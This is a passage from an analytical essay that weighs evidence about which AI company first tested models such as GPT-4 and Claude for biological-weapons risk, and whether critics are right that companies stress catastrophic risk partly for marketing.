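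Neither Amodei nor Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder who came from OpenAI, can say at first hand how OpenAI chose the fields for testing GPT-4, because both had left more than a year and a half earlier. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, was there at the time and would be a better witness. Former employees do not have to protect the company's image, but they may have careers in AI policy, where an early interest in biological risk would be a useful credential, so the four questions apply to them as well.

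Books about the companies need the same treatment. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* came out on 20 May 2025, more than two years after the GPT-4 system card, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Karen Hao*, which calls her the first journalist to profile OpenAI. Notes that a reporter took before the dispute existed could be worth more than any interview given after it. The subtitle, *Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*, also shows how attractive it is to build a story around one person. A book like this can settle who began the testing only where the writer quotes a document from the time or someone who took part, and placing a well-known person at the start of the story is not evidence.

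### When credit is a liability

Everyone has so far seemed to want credit for the first tests, but the company that began them could have a motive to play down its part. Some critics think that AI companies stress catastrophic risks to gain influence or publicity. If they are right, the company that began the testing may also have been the first to exaggerate those risks.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, the interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's emphasis on its mission "all marketing", according to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a related criticism in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She said Anthropic had concentrated too much on possible future catastrophes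 and too little on the harm current systems do, and had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". She was criticizing the company's safety policy as a whole, but biological weapons have been Anthropic's main example of a catastrophe.

The companies have kept the subject in public view. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some of its coming models to reach the "high-risk" level in its safety framework and worried that they could help novices make biological weapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covers a long essay by Amodei that includes biological agents among the possible outputs of future AI. Such warnings also signal to customers and investors that the products are powerful.

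Anthropic answered the sceptics in its September 2025 essay. It wrote that "our aim is not alarmism", classed a biological attack with AI's help as unlikely but extremely harmful, and admitted that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It also reported planning exercises lasting up to two days, in which specialists judged that people with access to Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with eight participants found no sign that Claude helped.

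A company that wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to publish the laboratory result. But a result like that also reassures customers that the product is safe, and Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that its testing helped it "move faster, not slower". The critics are therefore right that the companies benefit from this work, though that doesn't make the risk imaginary or change when each company began testing.

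The charge makes it harder to interpret a company's silence about its own role. When Anthropic presented biological risk in 2025 as a concern of the whole industry, it may have been crediting others fairly, or it may have wanted to avoid looking like the source of the alarm. In 2023 the company had written that work like Gryphon's needed "trusted third parties", and a sceptical reader could see even that as an attempt to borrow the specialists' authority. A company's failure to claim the idea is therefore only modest evidence that the idea came from someone else.
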